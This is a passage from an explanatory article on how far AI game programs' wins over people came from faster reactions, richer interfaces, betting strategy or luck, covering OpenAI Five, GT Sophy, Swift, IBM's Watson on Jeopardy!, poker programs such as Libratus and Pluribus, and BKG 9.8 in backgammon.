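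The Quake programs also played from the pixels on the screen, so they had no direct access to the game's state, such as the positions of hidden players. This makes the result more convincing than most, but it doesn't make the programs' vision equal to a person's. Canaan and colleagues observe that a program working from pixels can still judge some things much more accurately than a person can, such as whether a target is within range.

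The evidence for Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game, is narrower. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes GT Sophy, a Sony program that beat some of the world's best players. It normally responded in about 23 to 30 ms. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms, and all three versions still set faster laps than the best human players.

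These were time trials on a single track with no other cars. A driver who knows the track can plan each corner well in advance, so a delay should matter less than it would when another car suddenly brakes or changes direction. GT Sophy also received exact information about the cars around it, including those behind, which human players have to check in their mirrors or by changing the view. The delay tests therefore support the claim that GT Sophy was an excellent driver, but they don't show that it could have won its races against other drivers with human reaction times.

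### OpenAI Five had a human delay but not a human interface

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, the program that beat OG in 2019, consisted of five copies of the same neural network, one for each hero.

OpenAI Five's reaction delay came from how OpenAI connected it to the game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and that OpenAI Five received new information only on every fourth frame. The game then ran for another four frames while the network chose an action. OpenAI Five could therefore respond to an event 5 to 8 frames later (167 to 267 ms), depending on when the event happened, with an average delay of 217 ms.

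Berner and colleagues compare OpenAI Five's reaction time with a typical human reaction time of 250 ms in controlled experiments, and add that people are probably slower during a game. People in a simple laboratory test know what signal to expect and which button to press, while Dota 2 players in a battle have to notice one important event among many and decide how to respond. OpenAI Five's reaction delay did not depend on how much was happening. Canaan and colleagues cite Mike Cook, who noticed in 2018 that OpenAI Five interrupted enemy spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, although its reaction time was supposedly human.

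OpenAI Five's interface was even less like a person's. Each time it observed the game, it received about 16,000 values covering everything its team could see. People have to click on units to see some of these values, and move their view to see other parts of the map. OpenAI chose this format to study strategy instead of vision, and because producing images for every training game would have required many times more computing power. Berner and colleagues did not believe that the difference significantly biased the comparison with people, but they gave no measurement to support this. A Motherboard article called the advantages "basically cheating".

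The game was also smaller than the one professionals normally play. Dota 2 had 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI Five's matches used only 17 of them. A team can choose five heroes from 17 in 6,188 ways, and from 117 in about 168 million. The matches also excluded items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five used human-written rules to choose which items to buy. The restrictions applied to both teams, but they made some of the professionals' knowledge of the full game useless.

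OpenAI tested whether more heroes would have made training much harder. With 80 heroes, the program took roughly 20% longer to reach the same level than with 17. This suggests that OpenAI Five could have learned more of the game, but the experiment covered only the early stages of training, long before the program reached professional level.

There is better evidence that the interface alone was not enough to win. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professional teams at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, even though it already received the game as data and had a reaction time of about 200 ms. After eight more months of development, it beat OG 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch, which won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Programs with much the same interface could therefore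 differ greatly in skill. OpenAI published no test of OpenAI Five against OG with a camera and mouse, so how it would have done under those conditions is unknown.

A few days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to see whether creative opponents could beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing and sometimes before the main game had begun. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

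The 42 losses are more informative. Twenty-nine teams won at least one game, and according to Canaan and colleagues, one team won ten in a row. That streak would be practically impossible for a team with the average opponent's 0.6% chance of winning each game, so the team must have been much stronger than the others or found a method that worked repeatedly. As with AlphaStar's online games, the average is therefore a poor guide to how good players do once they have had time to study the program, and OG had only two games against it.

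### Drones race with different senses

Drone racing pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) reports that Swift, a program from the University of Zurich, raced real drones against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Swift and the humans flew the same type of drone but received different information about its flight.

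Swift had a sensor that measured the drone's acceleration and rotation directly, while the human pilots, standing on the ground, had to infer both from video. Swift also responded in about 40 ms, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. At racing speed, a drone covers several metres in the difference of about 180 ms. The humans had the advantage of faster cameras, which delivered 120 images per second compared with Swift's 30.

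Swift's margin over the pilots was small enough that a longer reaction delay might have reversed the result. But the race track was fixed and known in advance, as in the Gran Turismo time trials, so a program trained with a delay could learn to allow for it. Kaufmann and colleagues did not race Swift with a human pilot's delay, so their experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from faster reactions.

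In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera, which brought its view closer to a human pilot's. However, its onboard computer could respond without waiting for a person to watch a video and move a control stick, so the competition did not test the drone at human reaction times.

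## How much of Watson's Jeopardy! win came from the buzzer and the bets?

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which three players answer clues on almost any subject. Only the first to press a button, or buzz in, may answer, so the game rewards fast reactions as well as knowledge. In a match broadcast in February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more prize money on the show than anyone else. Over two games, Watson scored $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

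Jeopardy! clues are full of puns and vague allusions, and computers were very bad at answering them when IBM began work on Watson. About two dozen researchers needed four years to make Watson good enough. But a strong player also has to decide when to buzz, which clue to choose next, and how much to bet on certain clues. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2013), Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues estimated how much these decisions contributed to Watson's wins.

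### The rules that matter

A Jeopardy! game has two main rounds, each with 30 clues on a board of six categories. The five clues in a category increase in value from top to bottom. The player who last answered correctly chooses the next clue. The host reads it aloud, and then the players may buzz. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance to answer.

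Three of the clues, one in the first round and two in the second, are hidden Daily Doubles. Only the player who chose the clue can answer it, after betting between $5 and their whole score, or up to a fixed limit if their score is low. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, in which the players see a category, bet secretly, and then have 30 seconds to write an answer to a single clue. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice anyone else's score has a lockout, meaning they are guaranteed to win as long as they don't bet too much.

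Players don't buzz in on Daily Doubles or in Final Jeopardy, so buzzer speed directly helps only on ordinary clues. It also helps indirectly, because a player who answers correctly chooses the next clue, which may be a Daily Double.

### The race to buzz

The buzzers don't work while the host is reading a clue. When he finishes, a staff member switches on a light and activates them. Anyone who presses too early has to wait a fraction of a second before trying again, which is often long enough to lose the clue.

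IBM's Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board, and an electronic signal when the light came on. If it had an answer ready and was confident enough, it triggered a mechanical thumb mounted on an ordinary buzzer. An IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the show had wanted Watson to physically press a button for fairness, since people have to do so too. IBM and the show's owners had argued over such details for months, according to McKinsey's *Changing the game*, in which the former contestant Greg Lindsay describes his practice games against Watson.

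Watson pressed its buzzer mechanically, much faster than a human thumb can. Jennings wrote in Slate that in games between people, the fastest thumb wins more often than the fastest brain, and that Watson buzzed with perfect timing whenever it was confident. IBM answered that the best players listen to the host and try to press just as he finishes instead of waiting for the light, whereas Watson could only react to the signal. Gondek maintained that people could and did buzz faster than Watson's best possible reaction.

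*Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (2011), by a critic who signs as dreeves, called both Watson's reaction time and the humans' ability to anticipate when to buzz unfair advantages. But anticipation is much less reliable than Watson's reaction time. A player who presses slightly early has to wait, and one who presses slightly late loses to Watson. *Ed Toutant Report on Watson Jeopardy! Visit* (Toutant, 2010), a former contestant's advice to IBM, adds that people typically need several clues to get used to the timing. Watson didn't need that practice, and Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* quotes Jennings on how little its timing varied.

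Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when all three players tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 80% of the time against average contestants, 73% against champions, and 70% against grand champions, a group they modelled on the ten players with the most wins. Stronger players did better against Watson, which is consistent with IBM's argument, but even against grand champions Watson won about twice the one-third share it would have had if all three players were equally fast.

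These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the buzzer mattered. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that a grand champion tries to buzz on 85.5% of clues. If two such players decide independently, both try to buzz on about 73% of clues, only one tries on 25%, and neither tries on 2%. Watson would then get to answer at least 71% of the clues it wanted, assuming it did no worse against one opponent than against two. If it were only as fast as its opponents, it would win a third of the three-way races and half of the two-way ones, and so answer about 39% of the clues it wanted. Watson's advantage on the buzzer may therefore have nearly doubled the number of ordinary clues it could answer.

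The Daily Doubles suggest that Watson knew about as much as a strong human player, so its lead probably came from being much quicker. During the practice games, IBM's estimate of Watson's chance of answering a Daily Double correctly never exceeded 75%, even when Watson had answered every earlier clue in the category correctly. In past episodes, champions answered an average of 75% of their Daily Doubles correctly, and grand champions 80.5%. The comparison may slightly understate Watson's ability because it was still improving.

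But speed could not help when Watson had no good answer. In 55 practice games against champions, it won nearly three-quarters of the buzzer races it entered against both opponents, yet it chose the next clue only 50% of the time. On many clues it must have stayed silent, answered wrongly or failed to finish its calculation in time.

Tesauro and colleagues report no simulation in which Watson won only a third of contested buzzes, so nobody knows how many more games its speed helped it win. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) suggested a practical version of this test, either delaying Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second or letting the players take turns. He thought Watson would still have done amazingly well, but in a much closer match. Some commenters on his blog replied that the point was to play by the show's normal rules. Aaronson answered that the show had already made allowances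 for the computer, such as sending it the clues electronically, and could have made one for the humans.

Changing the questions would also make speed matter less. In quizbowl, a competition popular in American schools and universities, players can interrupt a long question as soon as they know the answer. The question starts with obscure facts and ends with easy ones, so an early buzz usually shows deeper knowledge. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, argue that this makes it a better test of both people and machines than *Jeopardy!*, where reflexes matter almost as much as knowledge. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, call the show's buzzers a gimmick that makes for good television. Viewers like to play along at home, which is difficult when players interrupt the question.

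### When to buzz

A fast player still has to decide which clues to attempt. Watson normally buzzed when it estimated that its best answer had at least about a 50% chance of being right. At exactly 50%, buzzing gains nothing on average, because a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. Staying silent also gains nothing, and it leaves the opponents free to take the money. Many of the contestants who practised against Watson thought this threshold was far too low, but Tesauro and colleagues later calculated that human contestants should go even lower early in the game, to about 44% on a $1,000 clue.

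Near the end of a game, how confident Watson should be before buzzing depends on the scores. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and one $800 clue remained before Final Jeopardy. Watson calculated that it should buzz however unsure it was, because a right answer would guarantee the win and a wrong one would leave it with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. After a wrong answer, the player in second place would have to answer the clue correctly to stay in contention, just as if Watson had not buzzed.

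People can make serious mistakes in these positions. In another practice game, Watson missed the last clue before Final Jeopardy, worth $2,000, and fell to $23,200. One opponent, a *Jeopardy!* champion, had $12,800 and could still have won, but buzzed, answered wrongly and dropped to $10,800, less than half of Watson's score. The champion had no reason to buzz, because a correct answer would not have improved their chances in Final Jeopardy. Such cases are too rare to affect many games, and Tesauro and colleagues guess that exact calculation near the end raised Watson's win rate by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

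### Betting on a Daily Double

Before betting on a Daily Double, a player needs to know how likely they are to answer correctly and how much the resulting score would help or hurt their chances of winning. Watson combined the two in one formula:

E(bet) = p × V(S + bet) + (1 − p) × V(S − bet)

Here S is the player's score, p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is the chance of winning the game from the position that follows. E is the player's equity, or estimated chance of winning, if they make that bet.

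A bet from an old episode shows how the arithmetic works. The contestant had $10,400, the opponents had $11,400 and $9,400, and this was the last Daily Double. Tesauro and colleagues assumed a 70% chance of answering correctly and simulated the rest of the game many times:

- A bet of $1,000 leads to a 39% chance of winning after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one. The equity is 0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 31%, or 36.6%.
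- A bet of the whole $10,400 leads to 70% after a right answer and 3% after a wrong one. The equity is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 3%, or 49.9%.

A player who bets everything and answers wrong will almost certainly lose, but betting everything is still much better on average. By these figures, it beats the small bet whenever the player has more than about a 47% chance of being right. The contestant bet $1,000, answered correctly and won the game, so the mistake was easy to miss.

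Watson estimated p from how many earlier clues in the category it had got right and wrong. For V, it used a neural network that had learned from millions of simulated games, much as Tesauro's TD-Gammon had in backgammon. The simulated opponents buzzed, answered and bet at rates taken from real episodes. Watson could then compare all the legal bets within seconds.

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and each opponent had $4,200 when it found a Daily Double early in the second round. It had answered the category's other four clues correctly, so its estimated chance of getting this one right was 75%. The bet that gave it the highest estimated chance of winning the game was about $9,300. At 45% confidence, the best bet would have been only $5, and at 85%, the full $11,000.

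IBM had made Watson slightly cautious, partly because its estimates might be wrong, so it bet $6,700 instead of $9,300. Watson answered correctly, but a wrong answer would have left it with $4,300, just ahead of both opponents. With the larger bet, a wrong answer would have left it with $1,700, far behind them. According to the simulations, the smaller bet lowered Watson's chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%.

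Better betting won Watson considerably more games in simulations. Watson won 61% of games when it followed simple rules that tried to protect a lead or catch up safely. It won 64% when it used the neural network to evaluate the scores but assumed the same chance of a right answer on every Daily Double, and 67% when it adjusted that chance to its record in the category. So about half of the improvement came from evaluating the game better, and half from better estimates of when its answers were reliable, which depend on question answering as well as betting.

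Human contestants bet much worse than Watson. Tesauro and colleagues studied the last Daily Double in more than 2,200 past episodes and found that the average bet was $2,870, compared with $6,220 for the calculated bets. They could not know how confident each contestant had felt, so they used two methods to estimate how much the human bets reduced the chance of winning. One replaced the human bets with calculated ones and kept the actual right and wrong answers, and the other assumed that each contestant had the average chance of answering a clue in that row correctly. The estimated loss was between 2.9 and 4.0 percentage points per bet. Players who were behind lost the most, about 5 points, because they most needed to take risks. Watson's average loss over all its Daily Doubles was about a quarter of a point.

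These were mostly ordinary contestants. IBM expected champions to bet almost everything when playing Watson, and they did in the practice games, so Watson's betting advantage over Jennings and Rutter was probably smaller. The error estimates also depend on IBM's own simulator, but a doubling of the average bet is too large to be explained by small errors in the model.

### The final bet

In Final Jeopardy, the best bet also depends on what the other players will bet. Suppose the leader has $12,000 and the second player has $10,000. The leader usually bets $8,001, enough to beat the second player's maximum of $20,000, and falls to $3,999 after a wrong answer. The second player can therefore bet up to $6,000 and still win whenever the leader is wrong, even if their own answer is wrong too. If the second player bets everything, they need a correct answer as well as the leader's mistake to win.

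Watson chose the bet that would do best against the way people had actually bet in past games. IBM did not look for an equilibrium strategy, as poker programs often do, because most contestants had never studied game theory. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Tesauro and colleagues replaced the real bets with Watson's in 2,092 past games without a lockout. The leaders' win rate rose from 65.3% to 67.9%, and the second-place players' rate rose from 28.2% to 34.4%.

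Some of Watson's betting rules changed its bet by a single dollar. In *Watson's wagering strategies*, Tesauro gives an example where Watson has $20,000 and its opponents have $13,000 and $7,000. Watson would normally bet $6,001 to stay ahead if the second player doubled their score, but here it would bet $6,000 and risk a tie. With the extra dollar, a wrong answer would leave Watson with $13,999, and the third player could win by doubling to $14,000.

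Final bets had less influence on the televised match. In the first game, Watson had $36,681 when it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, but it lost only the $947 it had bet, IEEE Spectrum reported. With a large bet, it could have lost most of its lead. In the second game, Watson entered Final Jeopardy too far ahead to be caught unless it bet recklessly.

Viewers wondered why Watson bet odd amounts like $947. According to Tesauro and colleagues, these bets came from a faster program that could compare every whole-dollar amount, not from Toutant's advice to IBM to avoid round numbers to make the opponents' arithmetic harder. In the practice games, Watson had considered only multiples of $100.

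### Finding the Daily Doubles

Watson could not bet on a Daily Double that an opponent found first. Most contestants started at the top of a category and worked down, but the show's producers rarely hid Daily Doubles near the top. IBM used about 3,000 past episodes to calculate how often a Daily Double had appeared in each square. Nearly all were in the lower three rows. The first column had the most and the second column the fewest, and the two in the second round were never in the same column.

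Watson used these frequencies as its starting estimates and updated them after every clue with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence. In the first round, with only one Daily Double, the calculation is simple. If square j turns out to be an ordinary clue, the chance for any other square i becomes

new p(i) = p(i) / (1 − p(j))

Suppose a square starts with an 8% chance of hiding the Daily Double. If players reveal other squares whose chances added up to 50%, and none of them was the Daily Double, the first square's chance doubles to 16%. The second round has two Daily Doubles, and finding one changes where the other is likely to be, so Watson tracked the probability of every possible pair of squares.

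Tesauro and colleagues tested several ways of choosing squares in simulated two-game matches against grand champions, with 500,000 trials in all:

| How Watson chose squares | Daily Doubles found | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, top to bottom | 32.2% | 62.1% |
| By the row frequencies | 51.0% | 68.6% |
| By all the location statistics, with Bayes' rule | 56.2% | 70.9% |
| As above, with smaller refinements | 56.2% | 71.4% |

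Watson chose about 51% or 52% of the clues under every method, so the gains came from where it looked for Daily Doubles rather than from choosing more often. Most of the improvement required only knowing that they tend to be in certain rows, which strong human players already knew. The more exact statistics added 2.3 percentage points.

The full gain of 8.8 points overstates Watson's advantage from the statistics alone, because the baseline Watson simply worked from the top left. Its simulated opponents always hunted for Daily Doubles, so they found more than two-thirds of them. If the producers had placed the Daily Doubles completely at random, as one commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested, each player would have found them roughly in proportion to the clues they chose. Watson would then have found about half, as it did when both sides used the row frequencies, and would probably have won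 nearly as many matches.

The last Daily Double of the televised match was Jennings's only hope of catching Watson. Using much the same reasoning as the computer, he concluded by elimination that it was behind one of two clues in the category "Legal E's", and he considered the choice between them a 50–50 guess. He chose the $1,200 clue, but the Daily Double was behind the $1,600 one, which Watson chose after taking control of the board.

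### Fifty per cent to seventy

Watson won 50% of its simulated games with simple strategies for every decision and 70% with all the advanced ones. Better bets added about 6 or 7 percentage points on Daily Doubles and about 3 in Final Jeopardy. Better choice of squares added between 3 and 9, and better buzzing near the end of the game added up to 1. Together, these gains come close to the 20-point difference.

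Three equally good players would each win about a third of their games. Watson won 50% with simple strategies, so its answers and its speed on the buzzer must explain much of its lead. Because IBM measured only the effect of improving Watson's strategy, nobody can tell how much of that 50% came from knowledge and how much from speed.

Watson still had to be good at answering questions to win. The simulated games had no actual clues. The simulator decided at random whether each player would buzz and answer correctly, using rates measured in real play, so even the version with simple strategies had all of Watson's skill with language. A player who usually answers wrongly has little use for a Daily Double, and Watson's formula gave the minimum bet at 45% confidence. FlowingData's *Where to Find Jeopardy! Daily Doubles* similarly says that hunting for Daily Doubles is a good strategy for good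 human players but wouldn't do much for someone with poor recall and little trivia knowledge.

The practice games give some reason to trust the simulator. Before Watson faced champions, the simulator predicted a win rate of 72.4%, and Watson won 39 of 55 games, or 70.9%. But with so few games, the true rate could easily have been several points higher or lower. Watson also never played a comparable series against champions with its simple strategies, so the 20-point gain comes only from simulation. Watson won 47 of 73 games in an earlier series using few of the advanced strategies, but those opponents were weaker, and IBM also improved Watson's question answering before the second series.

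### Human contestants adopt the tactics

People can copy Watson's choice of clues and the size of its bets, though not its reaction time. Lindsay copied both within a few games and became the only contestant to beat Watson three times in practice. He noticed that it often started with the most valuable clues, and he began to do the same. In his second game, he found a Daily Double this way, bet everything and answered correctly. In the third, he was behind and searched the board until he found the remaining Daily Double. He had never seen anyone play like that on television.

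Jeopardy! champion Chuck Forrest jumped around the board looking for Daily Doubles before Watson did, according to a commentary on Alabama Public Radio (2019). Arthur Chu annoyed many viewers by doing the same in 2014. James Holzhauer combined the tactic with very large bets in 2019. In his first 19 games, he found almost 80% of the Daily Doubles and got only four wrong.

Statistics from the fan-run website J! Archive suggest that most contestants changed their play well after Watson's match. In the 1994–95 season, players found the first Daily Double of the second round on clue 11.5 on average, according to *Jeopardy! Round Daily Double statistics for Season 11*. In the site's figures for later seasons, the average had fallen only to 10.5 by 2016–17, five years after the match, but was 7.9 in 2023–24 (season 40) and 7.7 in the first 50 games of 2025–26 (season 42). The average bet on these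 clues rose from $2,530 in 2016–17 to $4,292 in 2023–24, then fell to $3,864 in the 2025–26 games. The timing fits Holzhauer's influence better than Watson's, though four seasons are not enough to be sure.

Contestants can now study their bets with the same kind of calculation Watson used. Board Control's *How to Evaluate Daily Double Wagering*, by a former champion, describes a tool that estimates the chance of winning after every possible bet. The champion had once bet $4,000 when leading with $12,000 against opponents with $7,000 and $2,800. The tool put the best bet at $3,500, a trivial difference. It showed a larger error by a recent contestant, Prasad Patil, who bet $10,000 of his $14,800 on the last Daily Double. Assuming he had a 60% chance of answering correctly, his bet raised his expected chance of winning by about 24 percentage points, while betting everything would have raised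 it by about 35.

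## How do poker programs win through betting, and how much is luck?

The best poker programs pay almost no attention to how their opponents play, unlike Watson, which based its final bets in *Jeopardy!* on how past contestants had bet. The poker programs mix bets on strong hands with bluffs in proportions that opponents can't exploit even if they know the proportions, and they make money when opponents make mistakes.

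Most of this research uses Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages, with four rounds of betting. Players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. The best hand among those who stay in wins the pot. Two players must bet at the start of each hand. The larger of these bets is the big blind, and players often give win rates in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 bb/100.

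### How often to bluff

Suppose Ann and Ben have reached the last round of betting with P chips in the pot. Ann's hand is either certain to win or worthless. Ben has a bluff-catcher, a hand that beats Ann's worthless hands and loses to her strong ones. Ann can bet B chips or nothing, and Ben can only call or fold.

Let x be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. When Ben calls, he wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand. Calling and folding are equally good for him when

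x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, so x = B / (P + 2B)

Now let c be the share of Ann's bets that Ben calls. A bluff wins P when he folds and loses B when he calls, so bluffing and giving up are equally good for Ann when

(1 − c)P = cB, so c = P / (P + B)

If the pot and the bet are both 100, a third of Ann's bets should be bluffs, and Ben should call half of them.

Suppose Ann has a strong hand half the time. If she never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets, and she makes 50 chips on average. If she bets all her strong hands and half of her worthless ones, a third of her bets are bluffs, and she averages 75 chips however often Ben calls. With the right share of bluffs for each bet size, she would average about 67 chips by betting 50 and about 83 by betting 200.

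Ann doesn't need to know whether Ben is timid or reckless, but she also doesn't take full advantage of him if he is. If Ben folded 60% of the time, she could make 80 chips by betting every hand, but if he noticed and began to call every bet, she would make only 50.

These fractions depend on the game being very simple. There are no more cards to come, Ben can't raise, he never has the best hand, and he knows how often Ann has a strong one. Both care only about winning chips. In real poker, most hands fall somewhere between certain winners and worthless cards, so a program must calculate its betting rates for a huge number of situations.

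Opponents also have more ways to lose money in real poker. Provost and colleagues distinguish frequency mistakes, such as bluffing too often with a suitable hand, from choices that lose money even against an opponent who never adapts. A balanced strategy profits from the second kind without needing to identify who makes them.

### Learning from regret

Nearly all strong poker programs of the 2010s used some form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe for their program Libratus. In its basic form it works like this:

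1. The program starts by choosing at random at every decision.
2. It plays a hand against itself. Since it knows both sides' strategies, it can return to each decision and calculate what every available choice would have earned on average.
3. It subtracts what its current strategy earned from what each choice would have earned, and adds the difference to a running total called the regret for that choice.
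4. The next time it reaches that decision, it picks among the choices with positive regret, in proportion to their regret.
5. It repeats this over a vast number of hands and averages the strategies it has used.

For example, suppose that folding earns 0, calling earns 30 and raising loses 60. Choosing at random loses 10 on average, so the regrets are +10 for folding, +40 for calling and −50 for raising. Next time, the program folds 20% of the time, calls 80% of the time and never raises. Raising may become attractive again later, because the opposing side is learning too. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium strategy.

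Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, applied this to two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the variant it used, which resets negative regrets to zero so that the program returns to a choice that has long looked bad as soon as it proves useful. After Cepheus had trained for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, even a perfect opponent could have won only about 0.1 bb/100 from it. Someone who played that perfect strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years still could not have been confident of showing that Cepheus had a flaw.

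No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has about 10^161 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in the limit game. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore first solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bet sizes together. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy a blueprint. During play, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, constrained so that the opponent should do no better than against the blueprint. Overnight, it worked out replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. This filled gaps in its own strategy but did not target their mistakes.

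Libratus's detailed calculations during play made a large difference. Against an earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, its blueprint alone lost by 0.8 bb/100, give or take 1.5. With the calculations, Libratus won by 6.3 bb/100, give or take 2.8.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player no-limit hold'em, looked only a limited distance ahead because calculating to the end of every hand would have taken too much computation. It assumed that beyond that point each player might follow either the blueprint, a strategy computed in advance, or one of three versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This discouraged unbalanced strategies that an opponent could exploit by changing style. Producing the blueprint would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

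### Results against people

The standard error in this table is roughly how far luck would typically move the measured win rate from the true one.

| Match | Hands | Win rate (bb/100) | Standard error (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus against website visitors | 3,564,094 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
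| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Luck alone would very rarely produce such a margin, given the reported p-value of 0.0002. The figure of about 4 for Libratus follows from that p-value.

Most of Cepheus's opponents were casual players, so its overall win rate is weak evidence of how it would do against experts. To find the better players, Bowling and colleagues ranked everyone with at least 500 games by their results in half of those games. They measured Cepheus's results in the other half, so that a lucky streak that put someone in the top group could not also improve that group's score. The top fifth still lost 8.7 bb/100.

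The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus won 4.8 bb/100 against five professionals, but this is only 1.9 standard errors above zero, so the 95% confidence interval just includes breaking even. Pluribus also won in the other format, which makes luck a less likely explanation for both results, but the size of its advantage remains very uncertain.

### Why six players break the guarantee

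In two-player poker, Ann wins whatever Ben loses. If Ann plays an equilibrium strategy, Ben can at best break even on average, provided they take turns in the dealer's seat, which is worth nearly 9 big blinds per 100 hands in limit hold'em. Ann therefore profits, on average, from any costly mistake Ben makes.

With six players, Ben's mistake may benefit someone else at the table and even hurt Ann. Also, if each player calculates an equilibrium separately, their strategies may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from each other. Spacing everyone evenly is an equilibrium, and so is any rotation of that arrangement, so there are infinitely many. If three players each pick a place from a different arrangement, two of them may end up side by side. In two-player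 games where one side's gain is the other's loss, separately chosen equilibrium strategies always form an equilibrium.

Counterfactual regret minimisation is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. The evidence that Pluribus plays well is its results, so it is important to know how much of them could be luck.

### How many hands are enough?

If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of σ, then over n independent hands

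standard error of the average = σ / √n

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, found a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand in two-player no-limit hold'em with a big blind of 2 chips, or 13 big blinds. After 10,000 hands, the standard error of the average result is 13/√10,000, or 0.13 big blinds per hand. This equals 13 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice a strong professional's win rate.

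By the usual 95% standard, an advantage has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as more than luck. For an advantage of 5 bb/100, or 0.05 big blinds per hand, this requires

n = (1.96 × 13 / 0.05)², or about 260,000 hands

Even then, a player with exactly that advantage would pass the test only about half the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many hands.

Claudico, an earlier program, lost to four professionals by over 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. But the standard error was about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so even after 80,000 hands and a week of play, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

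AIVAT is a method for removing some of the luck from the score. Suppose a player's estimated winnings average 100 chips across every card that could come next, and are 160 with the card the dealer turns over. The card brought 60 chips of luck, so AIVAT subtracts 60 from the player's result. After an unlucky card, it adds chips instead. These corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either side, but poor estimates remove less of the luck.

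AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices and averages over the other private cards the program could have held. This requires knowing at least one player's strategy, which is possible for a program but not for a person. In the experiments by Burch and colleagues, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26 chips to about 8, so the same precision required a tenth as many hands. The figures for Pluribus already include this correction, and without it, 10,000 hands would have been too few to show much.

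### The dice that beat Luigi Villa

Luck alone can produce an impressive result, but unlike speed or calculation, it doesn't carry over to the next match. The clearest example in backgammon is the program BKG 9.8's 7–1 win over Luigi Villa, the new world champion, in a $5,000 exhibition match in Monte Carlo on 15 July 1979. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) calls it the first defeat of a world champion in a recognised intellectual activity by something people had made.

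Berliner, who wrote the program, nevertheless concluded that Villa was the better player. The match lasted only five games, and BKG 9.8 had somewhat better dice. The program made at least eight doubtful or bad moves, while Villa made no serious errors. When Berliner gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had a real choice, it picked a different move in 29. One of those moves was clearly better than Villa's, seven were clearly worse, and Berliner did not feel qualified to judge the others.

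Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player had about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class opponent in a match to 7 points, and a much lower chance in a match to 25. If BKG 9.8's chance was similar, its win was not very surprising. Villa may also have taken the match lightly because his opponent was represented by a comic robot that rolled around and bumped into things. The program still had to play well enough to take advantage of its dice rolls, and its moves impressed the experts who were watching.

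GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* measures this kind of luck by comparing a player's equity after each roll with the average over all possible rolls, much as AIVAT does with cards.

### Have language models played enough poker to rank them?

In 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em on the site PokerBattle.ai, with blinds of $10 and $20 in play money. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists OpenAI's o3 first with winnings of $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with $33,641 and Grok third with $28,796, after 3,799 hands each.

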